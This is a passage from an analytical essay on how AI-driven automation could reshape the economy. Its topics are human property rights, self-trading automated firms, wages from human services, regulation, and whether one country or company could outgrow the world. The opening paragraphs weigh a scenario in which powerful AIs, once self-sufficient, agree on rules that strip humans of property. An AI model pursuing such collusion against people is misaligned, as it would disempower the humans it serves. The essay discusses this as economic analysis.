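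Yudkowsky makes this argument about the whole planet. He says an extremely powerful AI would need a reason to leave people their sunlight, even though the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy and the AI would have the rest of the solar system at its disposal. He compares the AI to a man with $170 billion, who could give a stranger $77 and lose about the same fraction of his wealth, but doesn't. The AI would have to care about people, or get something from them that was worth more to it than the sunlight. Human labour would not be worth more, because the AI could use the same energy to run machines that did more work.

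People who expect law and property to survive find this comparison misleading. Many workers and shopkeepers get far more than $77 from billionaires by selling them labour or goods. Some countries have almost no army, and their stronger neighbours leave them alone because war usually costs more than trade. AIs would start out within existing legal systems, and unlike animals they could make contracts. They would probably also differ greatly in ability and wealth. An AI might avoid helping to confiscate human property because other AIs could later use the precedent against it.

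Pensioners are a better answer to Yudkowsky than workers and shopkeepers, since he argues that people would have nothing to sell that was worth the energy they used. Pensioners live on property and taxes while others produce, and nobody proposes to take what they have. But today's workers have a reason to respect this arrangement because they expect to grow old themselves, and AIs would need some other reason. Fear of setting a precedent for seizing property might not be enough if the AIs could agree on new rules that excluded people and still protected one another.

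There seems to be a strong case that law and property rights would hold in the first years, because the automated sector would need factories, sites and power stations owned by people, and a fight would put its own machines at risk. Once it could supply and defend itself, the survival of human property would depend mostly on the goals of the AIs or of the people controlling them, which economics cannot determine.

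### An economy that sells to itself

If people's work became worth so little, the machines might end up producing for each other. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, the company stops selling to motorists and makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each step is profitable, and by the end no person is involved.

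In Alexander's smallest version, one company uses steel to make mining robots and another uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they can keep trading even if nobody else wants steel or robots.

Whether such a loop grows depends on a simple condition. If a robot contains one tonne of steel and produces 0.2 tonnes a year for ten years, it yields enough for two robots, and the loop expands. If it breaks down after four years it yields 0.8 tonnes, and the loop dies out. (A real loop would need everything else in the supply chain as well.)

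Alexander doubts that this would happen by design, because the first companies exist to serve people, later ones exist to serve those companies, and somebody has to put up the money. He thinks people would remain "stockholders of last resort", so even a long chain of automated firms would end with a human owner. He worries instead that the economy could drift away from what people want. If there were a hundred companies between a mine and its human customers, and each passed on 99% of what the next one wanted, only 37% of what the customers wanted would reach the mine. He also cites a real case in which two pricing programs together pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

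He does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it. His scenario still illustrates how an automated sector could be its own main customer, though a person or government would have to want it to keep expanding.

The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discussed a less bleak version in 2026, in which machines build factories and do research largely for one another, while people continue to sell services to other people. Customers may want a human ballerina or barista, or a human doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if machines do the rest of the job. But people also buy machine-made goods, and machines don't buy human services, so the money people spend on those goods has to come back to them some other way.

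A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that. Suppose people spend a share *h* of their income on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Their wages then come only from *h*, and:

wages = income from ownership and benefits × *h* / (1 − *h*)

If *h* is 60%, every $40 of dividends or benefits supports $60 of wages, but if *h* is 10%, the same $40 supports less than $5. Without that outside income, spending would shrink with each round until nothing was left. Human services could therefore provide plenty of jobs, but only while people owned part of the machine economy or a government taxed it for them.

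Imas thinks *h* might stay fairly high. In one of his experiments, people offered real money for an art print, and they offered much more when they believed a person had made it. But when they heard that there were 500 copies, their offers for the human-made print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI-made one did not change.

Trammell's central prediction is that *h* will become small. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who foresaw automation and reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they could use, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell accepts that *h* could instead become large if machine-made goods stopped being interesting. Nobody has good data on which services people would still want from a human once a machine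 could provide them, so this part of the disagreement is likely to remain unresolved.

### Who could refuse permission

All this building would need sites, and governments decide what people may build on them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive growth. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but lists the intensity of regulation among the main uncertainties.

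Planning law can slow new production by delaying permits or by limiting how much can be built. A long wait for each permit delays the start, but owners who expect to double every year could apply for several years' worth of sites in advance. A limit on construction is more serious. Suppose an authority approves new plants equal to 3% of a country's existing capacity each year, and an automated sector starts at 0.1% of that capacity. If the sector doubles every year, the limit has no effect for the first five years. From the sixth year on, the sector can add only the same amount annually, and the limit could become the main obstacle to its growth.

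Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but doubts regulation could stop it. If one American state refused the robots, investors would go to a neighboring state, and the same would happen between countries. To prevent the build-out entirely, the United States and China would have to agree to block it, and then stop every other country from importing or developing the machines. He thinks someone would eventually give in to the temptation.

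This argument is more convincing for factories that can be built anywhere than for the suppliers they need at first. A permissive country with no turbine makers or chip plants would still have to buy from countries that might refuse to sell, and governments already restrict exports of AI chips.

Binder also worries that governments could stop needing their citizens' consent. Governments have long needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need neither and could ignore the public, as some oil states can. Voters could therefore have more control over the first automated plants than over later ones.

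The country that leads in AI would not necessarily own the new factories and robots. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes American AI systems directing workers in existing German factories to build robots. If a single company sold such AI, it could charge enough to keep most of the profit. If several companies competed, the factories' owners would keep more. In both cases, the robots and the factories that built the next generation of them would be in Germany. For this reason, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the US has a large lead in AI.

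### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A government that allowed automation early might gain a lead that others could never close. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the output of an otherwise equal rival. A country that began with a quarter of world output would have 57% if the rest of the world started two years later. But the first doubling would probably take four or five years, so the full advantage would appear only once both sides were growing at top speed. It would then stay fourfold as long as their growth rates were equal.

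For a lead to keep widening, growth itself has to speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* at 0.01, two economies that start at 60 and 40 and do not trade would develop like this:

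| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output a few weeks later, so it can describe only a limited period. Construction time would also weaken the effect, because it slows fast-growing economies more than slow-growing ones.

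Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so although the United States has about a quarter of world output, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and thinks AGI could push the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A quarter share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to other output by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

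Hanson would point out that no country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would hurt its economy. Forethought imagines a split that cuts everyone's output to a third. At one doubling a year, a country would recover from that in about 19 months, a delay that might seem worth accepting for permanent dominance. This assumes that the loss happens once and growth then continues as before. If the missing import were a lithography machine that took many years to reproduce, growth itself would slow. A gradual separation, which Forethought considers more plausible, would leave time to find substitutes.

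Forethought is least sure about the effect of copying. A country that is behind can adopt what the leader has discovered, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and can reverse-engineer any robot it manages to buy. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks this would take unusual unity, which might come from an alliance of democracies against authoritarian states or from a small group that had seized power.

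A reader in the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking and human spies could not join a team of AIs. The reader argues that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, given a long enough head start and no attack or severe embargo. The reader may be right about research secrets, but products would still leave the country unless it stopped exporting them, and it would need exports to pay for imports while it was small.

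An alliance could also split later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the alliance. Forethought replies that a common ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that within a single country the government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

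It also considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, which might acquire $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. After nine doublings the company would have $512 trillion. This would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, perhaps before competitors caught up in AI. It would take three to six years at Binder's doubling time of four to eight months for redesigned production, and nine years or more with present methods. Other companies would also be growing by then. Forethought called this outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and now considers it somewhat more plausible.

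Resources in space could make a country's economic lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output might lose its lead once technology stopped improving and others caught up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, catching up in technology would not be enough for others to match its output. Whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space depends on how far the first to arrive could exclude others, which Forethought leaves open.

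A country might not have to grow that large to dominate its rivals. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice a rival's GDP could be 30 years ahead in technology. That figure matches the roughly 30 years countries have recently taken to double their output. But a larger economy is not necessarily more advanced. American GDP is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, and British technology is not 90 years behind. The comparison makes more sense if AI does the research and a larger economy can run proportionally more AI.

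Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, which could matter more than any of these calculations. A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have a strong reason to act early, by sabotage or force if it had no better means. It might not need either in the first years, while the leader still bought turbines, machine tools and lithography equipment abroad, because supplying countries could demand a share of the new industry in return or refuse to sell.
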